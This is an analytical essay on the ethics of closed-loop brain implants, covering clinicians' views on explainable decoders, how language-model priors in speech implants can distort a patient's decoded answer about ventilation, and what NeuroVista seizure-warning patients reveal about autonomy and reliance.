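The interviews took place between August 2024 and January 2025 with 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland who work with closed-loop devices. Thirteen were neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists. Nine saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm or its number of layers. Eleven were most concerned about the outputs, including whether they were safe and helped patients. Only three brought up, without prompting, explanation tools such as feature rankings.

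The others still wanted some information. Nine favoured charts or summaries of the training data, which would help them judge whether a system suited their own patients, though four doubted that training data could cover the full range of symptoms. Seven wanted clear safety limits so that a device could not, for example, do something dangerous while a patient was driving. Most of these requests concern how reliable the decoder is and under what conditions, much as London and Durán and Jongsma would recommend.

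Clinicians' preferences don't establish what they need. Some of the 20 trusted a system more when it agreed with their "gut feeling", but such agreement is a weak reason to trust a decoder whose purpose is to detect things they miss. A psychiatrist who trusted only familiar conclusions would have dismissed the depression marker's early warning of a relapse. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports that experts agreed developers and hospitals should promote only trust that is justified and well grounded.

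The sample was also narrow. Every participant had published in the field, many joined through colleagues' referrals, and 18 of the 20 were men. Few decoders that learn from data have reached their clinics, so participants were mostly predicting what they would want. One participant guessed that the AI and its training data were irrelevant to 99.9% of patients, but the study did not ask any patients. A patient deciding whether to accept a change in stimulation may want reasons for it, even if a busy neurologist does not.

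### Explanations designed for the clinic

The most developed response to these findings is a proposal for "clinically meaningful explainability". Schopp and colleagues define it as a system's capacity to give users explanations they can interpret, act on and use in clinical reasoning. For example, a program that recommends new DBS settings should show which of the patient's data led to the recommendation, how similar settings have worked before and what side effects they might have, but it need not show the model's internal numbers.

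Their design, NeuroXplain, adds a dashboard to Medtronic's Summit RC+S, a research implant system. The clinician would see time-stamped signal recordings, the patient's activity and symptoms, and the current stimulation settings. The dashboard would show each recommendation with its supporting evidence, expected benefit and uncertainty. The clinician would approve or reject the recommendation and could label it "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant". The system would record disagreements, which engineers could use to retrain the model.

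The design offers much of what the interviewed clinicians asked for, and its record of disagreements would help anyone investigating a bad decision. The labels are a weak point. A model retrained on clinicians' opinions will learn to agree with clinicians, even when they are wrong. It needs data on patients' outcomes to learn which settings help. The system would also automatically label a case "matched" when the clinician's choice agrees with the recommendation, so a clinician who approved everything without looking would appear to confirm that the model was right.

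Some parts of the design could make the system more opaque. Schopp and colleagues suggest that a large language model could put the results into plain language, but such a model is also a black box and can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't match what the decoder does. They also hope that causal analysis will separate causes from correlations, but this depends on assumptions about what else might influence the signal, and the hormone story shows how easily people overlook such influences.

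The Summit RC+S is also an odd choice of device, because it uses a linear detector with up to eight inputs, which is close to the kind of model Rudin recommends. Engineers could show its weights directly. The dashboard might still help by relating the inputs to symptoms, but this device is not a hard test of whether anyone can explain a complex decoder.

NeuroXplain remains a design. Schopp and colleagues illustrate the dashboard with dummy data and report no results from clinicians or patients who used it. Two of the three researchers who conducted the interviews and the review, Schopp and Ienca, are also among the proposal's four authors, so the three are not independent of it. Schopp works for Boston Consulting Group, which funded her doctoral scholarship. Ienca has advised the OECD, the Council of Europe, the United Nations and the European Parliament on neurotechnology, and sits on the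 ethics board of IDUN Technologies, which makes earbuds that record EEG.

Schopp and colleagues want researchers to measure whether explanations improve understanding, decisions and patients' outcomes. A first study could give clinicians recommendations based on old recordings, including some recommendations that are deliberately wrong, and show the dashboard to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. If the explanations work, clinicians who see them should reject more of the wrong recommendations without rejecting more of the right ones.

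## Speech decoders and a patient's medical decisions

A clinician who doubts a recommended stimulation setting can reject it and rely on other evidence. But a speech implant produces sentences that appear to come from the patient, so a clinician who rejects one may overrule the patient. Accepting it is also risky, because the clinician may then act on words the patient never tried to say.

Speech implants are for people who can no longer speak intelligibly, often because of a brainstem stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, including those for breathing. Most of these implants record from the part of the motor cortex that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx, while the patient tries to speak.

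### From brain signal to sentence

In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues describe a man with ALS who joined their trial in 2023, aged 45. Surgeons placed 256 fine electrodes in his speech motor cortex. Every 20 milliseconds, the system takes two measures of spiking activity from each electrode. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns these measures into probabilities for silence and for the 39 speech sounds, or phonemes, of American English.

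Phonemes alone are not enough to identify the words he means, since some words, such as "no" and "know", sound the same. A language model therefore searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for sequences that fit the phonemes and are plausible English. Words appear on the screen as he speaks. When he stops, a large language model rescores the most likely candidates, and the final sentence typically appears about two seconds later.

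Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, treat decoding as estimating the probability of a sequence of words given the neural signal. By Bayes' rule, the most probable sentence is the one that maximises

P(signal | words) × P(words)

The first factor is the neural evidence, which is how likely this signal would be if the patient had attempted these words. The second is the prior probability of the words, which the language model calculates without using the signal.

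Suppose a doctor asks a patient about a breathing tube, and the patient tries to say "I don't want the tube". The signal is three times as likely under that sentence as under "I do want the tube". The language model gives the second sentence five times the prior probability of the first. The odds of "do" against "don't" are then

(1 × 5) : (3 × 1) = 5 : 3

The device shows "I do want the tube", which has a probability of 62.5% if these are the only two candidates. The patient sees the opposite of the intended answer, and the doctor cannot tell from the fluent wording that the neural evidence favored the intended one.

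If the patient tries again and the new signal independently favours "don't" by three to one, the two signals together favour it by nine to one. With a prior of five to one for "do", the odds are now 9 to 5 for "don't", a probability of about 64%. The system gets this result only if it pools the two signals and applies the prior once. A device that decodes each attempt separately will show "I do want the tube" twice, which the doctor may take as confirmation.

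A probability of 64% is far too low to act on. Raising it above 99% would take six such attempts, or five if the two sentences had started out equally probable. Most of the difficulty in this example therefore comes from the weak signal, and the same prior would do little harm if the signal were strong. *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* makes the related point that a system which classifies some sounds poorly must rely more on its language model to fill the gaps.

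Engineers can also give the language model less weight. Raising its prior to the power of one half would reduce odds of five to one to about 2.2 to one, and the device would show "I don't want the tube" at the first attempt. This would probably cause more errors in everyday conversation, where the more likely sentence is usually the right one.

*Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) describes a decoder that learns its prior from what the user has said before. This should help with names and favourite phrases. But if a patient has said for months that he wants the tube and then changes his mind, his earlier statements will bias the decoder against the new one.

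### What the accuracy figures cover

The man in the trial by Card and colleagues used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, and kept a full-time job. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the implant's software decoded more than 99% of words correctly when he tried to voice them. He later found that mouthing the words silently was less tiring and faster, but it was also less accurate.

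The table compares his results with those of three earlier systems, each tested in one participant. The figures for those systems come from *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS* (Vansteensel, Klein and colleagues, 2022), *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, and *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024).

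| System | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early trial with surface electrodes | 50 | 15 | 25.6% |
| Attempted speech to text | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Text, synthetic voice and animated face | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Card and colleagues, voiced attempts | 125,000 | 31 | under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, silent attempts | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

The improvement in accuracy is large, but nobody yet knows how well the newest decoder would work for other people. Conversation is also harder to decode than sentences read from a screen. Of 183,060 sentences in personal use, the man rated 53.3% as correct when first shown and corrected another 12.9%. He called 26.1% mostly correct, by which he meant that at least about two-thirds of the words were right. The remaining 8% or so were incorrect. Card and colleagues could not independently check these ratings, since only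 he knew what he had tried to say.

Word accuracy also counts all words equally. If a decoder turned "I don't want the tube" into "I do want the tube", the sentence would score 80%, because four of its five words are correct. At a word accuracy of 96.5%, about one five-word sentence in six would contain an error if errors were independent. Few of those errors would reverse the meaning, but researchers would have to count reversals separately to know the number.

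At least one developer was aware of this risk before the man had his operation. *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* (van Stuijvenberg, Broekman and colleagues, 2024) reports on focus groups held between March and June 2022 with 19 developers, five of whom worked on a speech implant. One respondent said that language models could make the device produce sentences the user did not specifically want to say, and that a model's biases could appear in its output. The speech developers also wanted the device to be fast, versatile and more natural than answering yes or no, and language models help with all of these. One respondent's warning does not show how many developers share the concern or how often such errors occur.

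### When a sentence is the patient's own

Maslen and Rainey distinguish semantic accuracy, where the output matches what the user wanted to say, from ownership, where the user endorses the content as representing their views, feelings or wishes. A device could reproduce an intrusive thought word for word, yet the user might not endorse it. Semantic accuracy can also be hard to judge. People often start speaking with only a general idea of what to say, which Maslen and Rainey call "hazy intentions", so there may be no finished sentence to compare with the output.

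When a patient attempts the word "don't" and it appears on the screen, it is the patient's own statement if the patient meant to say it to someone. A person thinking about ventilation may silently rehearse both accepting and refusing it, and one developer of speech decoders worried that a device might pick up such an internal monologue. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) cites research in which inner and attempted speech had overlapping neural patterns but differed along a dimension related to the intention to move. Designers can add protection by also requiring deliberate muscle activity or a keyword that unlocks the decoder.

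If the device shows "do" and the patient changes it to "don't", the corrected word is even better evidence, because the patient has read the sentence and acted to change it. If the patient has not responded to a suggested word, it is not yet the patient's statement, because the patient may be tired or still trying to select the correction button.

An accepted suggestion is harder to classify. In their review, van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine a user who reads a nearly correct prediction and thinks, "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" They suggest that this could influence how users think and see themselves. The effect hardly matters for a thank-you, but a patient who is undecided about a ventilator might adopt whichever answer appears first.

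By Maslen and Rainey's standard, the decoded answer counts as the patient's own once the patient endorses it. But endorsement is weak evidence of a settled decision if the patient would have endorsed the opposite answer just as readily. A clinician could test for this by showing the patient both answers in random order, with "I haven't decided" as a third choice.

Accepting near misses can also affect later output. The system that Card and colleagues built retrains itself on sentences the user has marked as correct, so if he marks a near miss as correct, the decoder learns to associate his neural signals with words he did not attempt. Card and colleagues had asked him to mark a sentence as correct only if it was exactly what he had tried to say.

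Maslen and Rainey compare speech implants with predictive texting, where a person can read a draft before sending it. They expected continuous speech devices to have no drafting stage, but the newer system lets the man read and correct a sentence before deciding whether a synthetic voice should speak it. Their worry still applies to devices that turn neural signals directly into sound, and to conversations where other people are already reading the screen.

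### Accepting or refusing a ventilator

As ALS weakens the breathing muscles, some patients choose a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe through which a ventilator can supply air. It can prolong life, but the paralysis still progresses. Vansteensel and colleagues report that about 6% of people with ALS in the United States have this treatment, compared with about 30% in Japan. Many tracheostomies happen in an emergency, without a planned discussion. Patients who do have that discussion often consider whether they will still be able to communicate, so the prospect of a speech implant can affect their decision.

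Even a correctly decoded answer is not valid consent if the patient lacks the capacity to decide. Vansteensel and colleagues cite a study of a large ALS clinic in which up to 20% of patients were only marginally capable, or clearly incapable, of consenting to treatment. *Ethical issues with brain-computer interfaces* questions what responses through an interface reveal about a locked-in patient's cognitive capacity. Language models make capacity even harder to judge because they can turn disordered speech into a fluent sentence. A psychiatrist assessing capacity should therefore consider whether the patient's reasons are coherent over a conversation, and give little weight to grammar.

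If a speech decoder displays an acceptance when the patient has refused treatment, the patient may undergo unwanted surgery and then depend on the same device to ask for the ventilator to be switched off. The opposite error, displaying a refusal when the patient has accepted, may lead to the patient's death. Vansteensel and colleagues warn that a mistakenly decoded wish to withdraw treatment could have irreversible consequences.

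It is fairer to settle beforehand on how to check patients' decoded answers, and to use the same checks for acceptances and refusals, than to check refusals more carefully. If doctors repeat the question only after a refusal, they will miss false acceptances, and some patients who do refuse will eventually appear to agree because of a decoding error. In an emergency with no time for checks, doctors can start ventilation and ask again later, unless the patient has already made a valid refusal.

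Trials may provide little evidence about refusals of treatment made through a speech decoder. The developers of speech decoders said they generally preferred participants who had chosen invasive ventilation or would choose it later, partly because this showed motivation to go on living. People who would refuse a ventilator may therefore be rare among those who test these implants.

### Possible checks and what they cost

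Repeating a question requires no extra equipment. As the worked example shows, the system has to combine the neural evidence from all the attempts, or the prior may produce the same error each time. The attempts also need to be independent. A bad connection can affect every answer in a session, so repeating the question on another day is more informative than repeating it three times in an hour. Repetition takes the patient time and effort, and fatigue was one of the things that affected accuracy for the man in the home trial.

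A doctor could check a decoded answer by asking "Do you want the tube?" and later "Would you rather live without the tube?" A patient who refuses the tube will attempt "no" and then "yes". If the decoder is biased towards "yes", it may show "yes" both times. The doctor would then know that something is wrong, but not whether the decoder made a mistake or the patient misunderstood, and a tired patient can easily misunderstand a reversed question. The doctor should also finish speaking before the patient answers, because hearing speech activates some of the same cortex as producing it.

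The patient can confirm the answer through a second channel, such as looking at a button, blinking or making some other movement. Eye gaze is especially useful because it bypasses both the implant and the language model. The man in the home trial selected buttons by looking at them for half a second to a second, and told the researchers he had chosen the wrong accuracy rating for less than 1% of sentences.

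Using gaze takes effort, however, and the patients who most need an implant may be unable to control their gaze. Vansteensel and colleagues report that 10 to 17% of people with ALS cannot communicate at all. They also cite a study in which about 18% of patients on invasive ventilation for more than five years had lost all voluntary movement, including eye movement. These patients could instead confirm an answer by attempting a hand movement, which would be decoded as a click. This would avoid the language model but still depend on the implant, so a hardware fault could affect both the answer and its confirmation.

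**Switching off the language model** removes the prior but also much of the accuracy. In the early 50-word trial, decoding from the neural signal alone correctly identified 41.7% of individual words according to Vansteensel and colleagues, and 47.1% according to *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria*, which appears to describe the same trial. Guessing would have been right 2% of the time. With a language model, about three-quarters of the words in decoded sentences were correct.

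For a single decision, the system could offer a few answers with equal prior probabilities, so a clinician would not need to switch the model off entirely. In the worked example, "I don't want the tube" would then have a probability of 75% after one attempt. However, the patient could not give an answer that is not on the list, such as "yes, but only until my daughter's wedding". The patient could spell such an answer letter by letter, but this would be slow.

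In their review, van Stuijvenberg and colleagues suggest that users could switch between a fast setting for everyday conversation and a slower one, with more control, for discussing medical consent. They also suggest that conversation partners ask further questions to confirm an answer, but warn against continuing to doubt the user after repeated confirmation. Patients who can speak do not usually have to refuse a treatment repeatedly. Once an answer has passed the agreed checks, the clinician should treat it as the patient's answer, even if it is unwelcome.

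### Without the device

The strongest reply to worries about language models is that the patient may otherwise have no voice. Before the implant, the man in the home trial communicated at 6.8 words a minute through people who had learned to interpret his speech, and at 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. With the implant, he averaged 56 words a minute. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues' review cites the argument that language models give users more control, because decoding from neural signals alone is too inaccurate for them to say what they mean.

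This is a good reason to use language models in conversation. A human interpreter also fills gaps from context, so the patient's words already depended partly on other people's guesses. It is a weaker reason to act on a single unchecked sentence about ventilation, because patients can use the language model for conversation and still have that answer checked.

If doctors disregard the device, they may have to rely on relatives or on their own judgement, and both can also be wrong. Vansteensel and colleagues report that caregivers, and physicians with little experience of ALS, may underestimate patients' quality of life. These caregivers and physicians may therefore assume that a patient who would accept a ventilator would refuse it. A decoded answer that has passed several checks could be better evidence of the patient's wishes, even if some doubt remains.

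Poppe and Elger (2023), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions*, argue that allowing people who can no longer move at all to end their lives through an interface might, paradoxically, prolong and uphold their quality of life. One possible reason is that patients who trust they can stop treatment later have less need to stop it while they can still speak. If hospitals never acted on refusals decoded by an interface, some patients might refuse ventilation earlier.

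## Autonomy when an implant gives advice

An advisory device leaves decisions to the patient, which seems to preserve her autonomy and might even increase it. But a patient who checks the device's light before every bath and bus journey may come to depend on it, and philosophers disagree about whether she is still autonomous.

### What autonomy is

Autonomy is the capacity to decide and act on one's own reasons and values. It differs from freedom of action, which is the range of things a person can do. A prisoner has little freedom of action but can still think for himself. A patient with epilepsy who can now take a bath alone has gained freedom of action. Whether she has also gained autonomy depends on why she takes the bath and whether she understands the risk.

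A patient can feel in control without being autonomous. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* cites research in which users wrongly claimed to have caused an action. A seizure warning that came on at random could make a patient feel more in control for months without helping her avoid any danger.

Authenticity concerns whether a person's wishes, moods and traits are really her own. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) gives the example of someone who accepts that there are good arguments against eating meat but eats it anyway. She acts against her own judgement, but this inconsistency can be part of her authentic self. A shy person who decides after long thought to take a job in sales acts autonomously but out of character.

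On a procedural account of autonomy, whether a choice is autonomous depends on how the person reached it. The choice is autonomous if she understood the situation, could weigh the options, would on reflection accept her motives as her own, and chose without anyone deceiving, manipulating or forcing her. She may choose anything, so a reckless choice can be as autonomous as a careful one. Christman's definition, which excludes manipulative forces, fits this type. Kiener and Douglas, in *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, add that an autonomous person carries out her decisions, with or without support from others.

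A relational account holds that people develop and use these capacities only with the support of other people and institutions. On this view, a person is autonomous to the extent that her relationships and circumstances allow her to form her own aims, be treated as entitled to decide, and have the means to act. *The meaning of “total pain” in the context of living and dying*, a paper on dementia, contrasts traditional accounts, in which the self reasons alone and other people are a potential threat, with relational accounts, which focus on the outside conditions autonomy needs.

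Whether an implant increased a patient's autonomy can depend on which account of autonomy we use. The IEET essay quotes someone from the NeuroVista trial who said, "I didn't need to rely on my family so much." If autonomy means independence, this is a gain. On a relational account, relatives can help a person live as she chooses, so whether the patient gained by partly replacing her family's help with a device depends on what that help had been like.

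### The argument from reliance

Gilbert based his 2015 paper on a pilot study with one NeuroVista patient. The patient reported more control over life, but Gilbert still saw a threat to autonomy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous person controls her own choices.
2. A patient cannot control what an advisory device predicts, yet its predictions set off her decisions.
3. If she relies on them heavily, she may become passive and stop noticing other signs that could guide her equally well.
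4. She may then feel powerless, and it becomes hard to tell where the advice ends and her own decision begins.
5. So heavy reliance on an advisory device may threaten her autonomy.

The argument depends on how heavy reliance on the predictions affects the patient's other ways of judging risk. Her lack of control over the predictions is, by itself, weak evidence that she has lost autonomy. Nobody controls a thermometer reading or a weather forecast either, and a warning light would be useless if a patient could change its color at will.

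Many patients have other ways to tell that a seizure is coming. Some have an aura, an experience that precedes a seizure. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation* (Gilbert, O'Brien and Cook, 2018) mentions one that took the form of Kermit the Frog. If a patient learned to disregard her aura because the device's light was blue, indicating a low risk of seizure, she would lose a useful warning. An interview with one patient cannot show whether or how often this happens.

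The argument also conflates control with the feeling of control. A patient may feel powerless because an implant correctly warns her of a risk she already faced. That feeling may be a serious harm, but she may actually have more control over her life than before.

*Why Won't You Listen To Me?* (2023), which Gilbert wrote with Alessio Tacca, states the worry more precisely by treating an advisory device as an epistemic authority, roughly a source people believe because it seems better informed than they are. The danger is that a prediction replaces the patient's choice when it should only supplement it. It may be sensible for her to defer to the implant about the risk, since it records signals she cannot perceive. But as Durán and Jongsma argue about medical algorithms, a reliable result does not determine what should be done.

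### Replies to Gilbert

The IEET essay applies a test from the philosopher Joseph Raz. An autonomous person can reason about how to reach her goals, has an adequate range of options, and is free from coercion and manipulation. People can meet each condition to varying degrees.

A seizure warning does fairly well on all of them. It may help a patient avoid a seizure, during which she could not think at all. It takes away none of her options, and she can ignore it. She could no longer freely ignore it if her health insurer covered only patients who followed the advice. The threat to her autonomy would then come from the insurer's rule, because the device and its forecasts would be the same.

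Gilbert reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year as his warning. In *Are Predictive Brain Implants an indispensable feature of autonomy?*, Gilbert and Cook (2015) drew on a study of patients with the implant and concluded that such devices are "an indispensable feature of autonomy" rather than a threat to it. "Indispensable" is too strong, because it implies that people with this kind of epilepsy cannot be autonomous without an implant, and many of them plainly run their own lives. The patients' reports support the weaker claim that a device can help some people make decisions that seizures had prevented.

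Timothy Brown replied to Gilbert with a relational view of advisory implants. *Deep brain stimulation and relational agency*, a commentary on Brown's later work, explains that he regards stimulators as less than full fellow agents but more than props, so users must sometimes "negotiate and collaborate" with them. Goering, Brown and Klein (2021), in *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency*, argue that agency is key to identity, authenticity and autonomy. On such a view, an outside influence does not in itself threaten a person's autonomy, and it may be part of a relationship that helps her act as she wants.

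"Negotiate" is an odd word to use about a patient and a warning light, because she would have to negotiate with the people who can change its threshold. Richter similarly writes that users and developers can align their expectations, whereas the relation between a user and a system is one-sided. The relational view is most useful if it leads someone to ask whether the engineers and neurologists behind the device listen to the patient.

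The philosopher Eldar Sarajlic thinks Gilbert's worry is really about authenticity. A patient who has long understood herself through her illness may gain control over her life but lose her sense of who she is. She may then take risks she would once have avoided. Sarajlic expects the loss to be partial and temporary, since people's identities keep changing anyway, and he suggests therapy after surgery to help patients adjust.

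In his reply, César Palacios-González used the term "decisional vulnerability" for cases in which a person's condition makes her choices easier to sway. Kiener and Douglas cite this reply when they discuss patients who might be unable to resist turning up their own stimulation. In one of their invented cases, Daniel finds a setting that makes him deeply calm, and he chooses stronger and more frequent stimulation until the pursuit of calm dominates his life. A patient who is terrified of seizures may similarly be unable to disregard a warning light that she has good reason to doubt, though because of fear rather than pleasure.

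### What six NeuroVista patients said

For *Embodiment and Estrangement*, Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) held open-ended interviews with six of the 15 people who had received the NeuroVista implant. Five interviews were in person and lasted about an hour each, and one was by email. The researchers coded the transcripts by hand and grouped the answers under three themes: living with epilepsy, the sense of control and the sense of self.

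Four patients said the device had given them more confidence or control. Patient 1, who could now do things such as play cricket, said, "I could push on and do what I wanted to do." Kiener and Douglas quote what is evidently the same remark as "push on or off", which makes it sound as if he were operating a switch, but the NeuroVista device gave no stimulation for him to switch off. Patient 2 did things he or she would not normally have done. Patient 5 had more confidence "in some respects".

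Patient 6 went much further, describing the device as "like an alien at first", then like a teddy bear that she kept near her at night, until eventually "it became me". She slept better, felt able to bake and shower safely, made decisions without worrying about what might happen, and said that "nothing could stop me".

Gilbert and colleagues take this last remark as a sign of a distorted view of her own capacities. They class it as "restorative" self-estrangement, their term for finding oneself changed after surgery. But they admit that such interviews cannot establish whether a patient's account is accurate, and they offer no separate evidence that she overestimated what she could do. Their concept of self-estrangement is also so broad that it covers both a patient who says she found herself and one who feels she has lost control.

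Patient 4 ignored the signals and "just kept on doing my own thing". This can be a fully autonomous choice. It is also evidence that patients do not inevitably come to rely on an advisory device, even when it is implanted and they carry its display with them.

Patient 3 had had seizures since she was sixteen and had coped partly by pretending that her epilepsy did not exist. The device was "always beeping and always red". It made her feel that she had no control over what she was going to do, and that she was sick all the time and different from everyone else. Before she had the device, she had felt strange only during a seizure. She became very depressed, and recognised the feeling from earlier depression.

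Her account fits Sarajlic's emphasis on identity, but the change went in the opposite direction. He was concerned about people who build their identity around an illness and then lose it. Patient 3 had kept epilepsy out of her self-image until the warnings forced her to include it.

Another explanation is that the device did not work well for her. A patient cannot use a light that is always red to judge when to be careful. Gilbert and colleagues do not report how much of the time her warning was on or how many seizures it caught. Her distress may have come from receiving forecasts at all, in which case she would have been better off without the device. It may also have come from a badly chosen warning threshold, which an engineer could have changed.

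Kiener and Douglas suggest a different remedy for patients whom warnings make anxious. They distinguish type transparency, which is knowing that a device is there and what it does in general, from token transparency, which is knowing each time it acts. Their hypothetical patient Maya chooses a "Stealth Mode", in which her implant prevents seizures without alerting her. This would not have helped Patient 3, because her device could only warn of seizures, not prevent them. A display that she could consult when she wished might have been easier to live with.

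Six interviews can establish that a reaction occurs, but they provide very little evidence of how common it is. Patient 3's account shows that patients are not always simply grateful for more information about their illness. If the six had been a random sample, the exact 95% interval would run from about 22% to 96% for the share of patients who gain confidence, and from under 1% to 64% for the share who react as Patient 3 did. They were volunteers, so even these wide intervals may be too narrow.

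The interviews also cannot separate the effect of the forecasts from other influences, such as the attention that comes with being in a trial, or Patient 3's earlier depression. The ethics committee approved the interview study in March 2013, nearly two years after the trial finished enrolling patients, so at least some of the answers probably rely on memory. Two of the interview study's four authors, Cook and O'Brien, had helped to run the trial, and some patients may have been reluctant to criticise their doctors' device. Most importantly, the patients' confidence does not show that they judged risks better. To test that, researchers would have needed a record of what the patients did when the light was red, white or blue.

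*Embodiment and Estrangement* recommends measuring patients' self-image before surgery and preparing them for the possibility that it will change. It also says that, until more is known, doctors may decline to implant such devices in patients who already have illness-related problems with self-image. In support, it cites an earlier study of 17 people with deep brain stimulators, in which patients who felt more alienated by their illness before surgery felt more estranged from themselves afterwards.

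The advice to prepare patients is sensible and easy to follow, but the case for excluding some of them is weaker. Patient 6 said that epilepsy had been "an opposition to me" and had caused her depression, anguish and teasing. A rule strict enough to exclude Patient 3 might also have excluded her, the patient who reported the greatest benefit. Gilbert and colleagues reply that a trial is not treatment, so people excluded from one lose no treatment. But if trials leave these people out, doctors will have no evidence about them when the device reaches ordinary clinics.

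Patients with other implants have had similarly mixed experiences. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review of studies on removing implants, found reports that some people felt powerless or like a machine and others felt liberated by what they could now do. Those who felt liberated have the most to lose if a trial ends and the device has to be removed.

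### Four cases

Suppose a patient stays at home whenever her seizure-warning light is red. She has thought about the forecasts, decided that a seizure in the street is worse than a lost afternoon, and would make an exception for a job interview. A procedural account of autonomy counts her obedience as autonomous because the policy is her own, even though a warning triggers each decision. A record of her movements would not distinguish her from a patient who stays at home on the same days because she panics at the light and cannot consider doing anything else.

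On a relational account, her autonomy also depends on what happens if she ignores the light. If her husband watches the display and will not let her leave the house while it is red, the warning has given him a new way to control her. She might then need a display that only she can read, since changing the forecasts would not solve this problem.

Kiener and Douglas argue that when an influence is hard to resist, this is a reason to suspect a loss of autonomy but does not prove one. They imagine Alex, a student whose implant makes him feel tired when he should stop studying to avoid a seizure. He can hardly resist the urge to rest, but resting serves his own aim of staying well, and he would not stop without the urge. The example supports their conclusion because the implant promotes something Alex wants. On the night before an important exam, he might prefer to risk a seizure, and the tiredness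 would stop him from acting on that preference.

Another patient goes swimming alone whenever no warning is on, so she has more freedom of action than before. Suppose her device is the one in the earlier worked example, which misses one seizure in five. If she swims for ten hours a month, she has about a 16% chance of at least one seizure in the water within a year. If she knows this and swims anyway, a procedural account gives no grounds for objecting, because people may take risks for things they love.

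If she thinks that no warning means no risk, she has misunderstood the choice she is making. She is also over-relying on her device, because over-reliance means trusting a source more than its record supports. It doesn't depend on how often she uses the device, and a patient may consult hers twenty times a day without over-relying on it. For the swimmer, the obvious remedy is to tell her the figure and check that she has understood it.

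A false warning can worsen a patient's decision without making it any less her own. Suppose a loose connection turns the warning light red, and a patient cancels a trip that would have been safe. She still weighed the evidence she had and acted on her own priorities. In the same way, a traveller who misses a train because the station clock was slow still decided when to leave the café.

The conclusion changes if false warnings are frequent and she cannot detect them. If she keeps cancelling trips she wants to take because of a danger that does not exist, she is not living as she means to. Kiener and Douglas define autonomy to include carrying out one's decisions as well as making them, so by their definition she has lost some autonomy even though her reasoning is sound. It is worse if the manufacturer knows the device gives too many warnings and does not tell her, because then the company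 is deceiving her.

The hardest cases to judge are those in which the same implant gives advice and alters the mood in which the patient considers it. The NeuroVista device only recorded, so its patients' experience provides no evidence about such cases. Kiener and Douglas imagine Robert, who has bipolar disorder and an implant that steadies his emotions. He is considering a stressful job in a city far from his family, friends and therapist. Each time he starts to feel anxious about the move, the implant calms him, so he never feels the worry that ought to count against it. He takes the job and his health suffers.

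Suppose the implant had also displayed a message telling Robert that he was well enough to move. The message would have seemed reasonable to him partly because the implant had made him calm. On a procedural account, his autonomy depends on whether he would endorse the decision on reflection, but the implant has affected his reflection too. Switching it off would not make his judgment neutral, because untreated bipolar disorder also distorts decisions.

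A relational account can bring in people who knew the patient before, though they may be wrong about her too. Richter discusses Cora, a fictional woman with a stimulator for depression. Cora, her family and her friends all hope it will bring back the Cora they remember. If she recovered and wanted a different life, her family and friends might mistake her new wishes for a side effect.

The implant may also treat a normal emotion as illness. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* describes a patient whose stimulator counteracts her sadness at a friend's funeral as though her depression were getting worse, so she seems detached to everyone else. Richter doubts that engineers can easily prevent this, because psychiatrists themselves disagree about where grief ends and depression begins. Until 2013, the American diagnostic manual excluded bereavement from the diagnosis of major depression.

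### Depending on a device, a doctor or a drug

Richter argues that guidelines for brain-computer interfaces should start from autonomy rather than list it as one value alongside privacy, safety and justice. He borrows a distinction between levels of autonomy from the philosopher Christoph Hubig. Operational autonomy is some freedom to choose the means to a given end, as in a driver-assistance system. Strategic autonomy is some freedom to choose or rank goals within a general aim, as when a self-driving car takes a detour to avoid traffic. Moral autonomy is the ability to recognise a principle as one's own reason for acting, and Richter holds that no machine has it.

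In his view, a patient may delegate operational or strategic tasks to an implant if this preserves or increases her autonomy. For strategic tasks, she must also be able to "comprehend, assess, challenge, or interrupt" what the device does. Estimating the risk of a seizure is an operational task. Recommending that she cancel a journey is a strategic one, because it ranks safety above the journey, but she delegates little as long as she treats the recommendation as advice. Richter adds that being kept informed brings more control but also more responsibility, because a patient who gets on her bicycle after a warning has knowingly taken a risk.

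The principle gives less guidance than it seems to, because applying it requires already knowing what preserves a patient's autonomy, which is exactly what people dispute about Patient 6. Because the condition uses the word "or", an off switch would satisfy it even if the patient understood nothing about the device. Richter also says that a person brainwashed into doing something bad still acts autonomously at the operational and strategic levels, so a patient could keep both kinds of autonomy in circumstances that nobody would accept.

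Comparisons with familiar kinds of dependence are more helpful. A person who takes tablets for epilepsy depends on them, but few people would call her less autonomous for it. The IEET essay makes the same point about diabetics with automated insulin pumps and compares reliance on an advisory implant with reliance on Google Maps. Racine, Quintal and Sample (2017), in *Neuroessentialism in discussions about the impact of closed loop technologies*, argue that the artificial pancreas, which monitors and delivers insulin, also raises significant issues of agency and identity. If they are right, dependence on an implant is not necessarily worse because the implant is in the brain.

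A patient who depends on a doctor can usually ask for reasons, explain that she would rather risk a seizure than lose her job, and get a second opinion. An implant's seizure forecast takes no account of her job, and another clinic can't check it without the implant's recordings. The difference is smaller if she has a neurologist who will discuss the forecasts with her and change the threshold when it doesn't suit her life.

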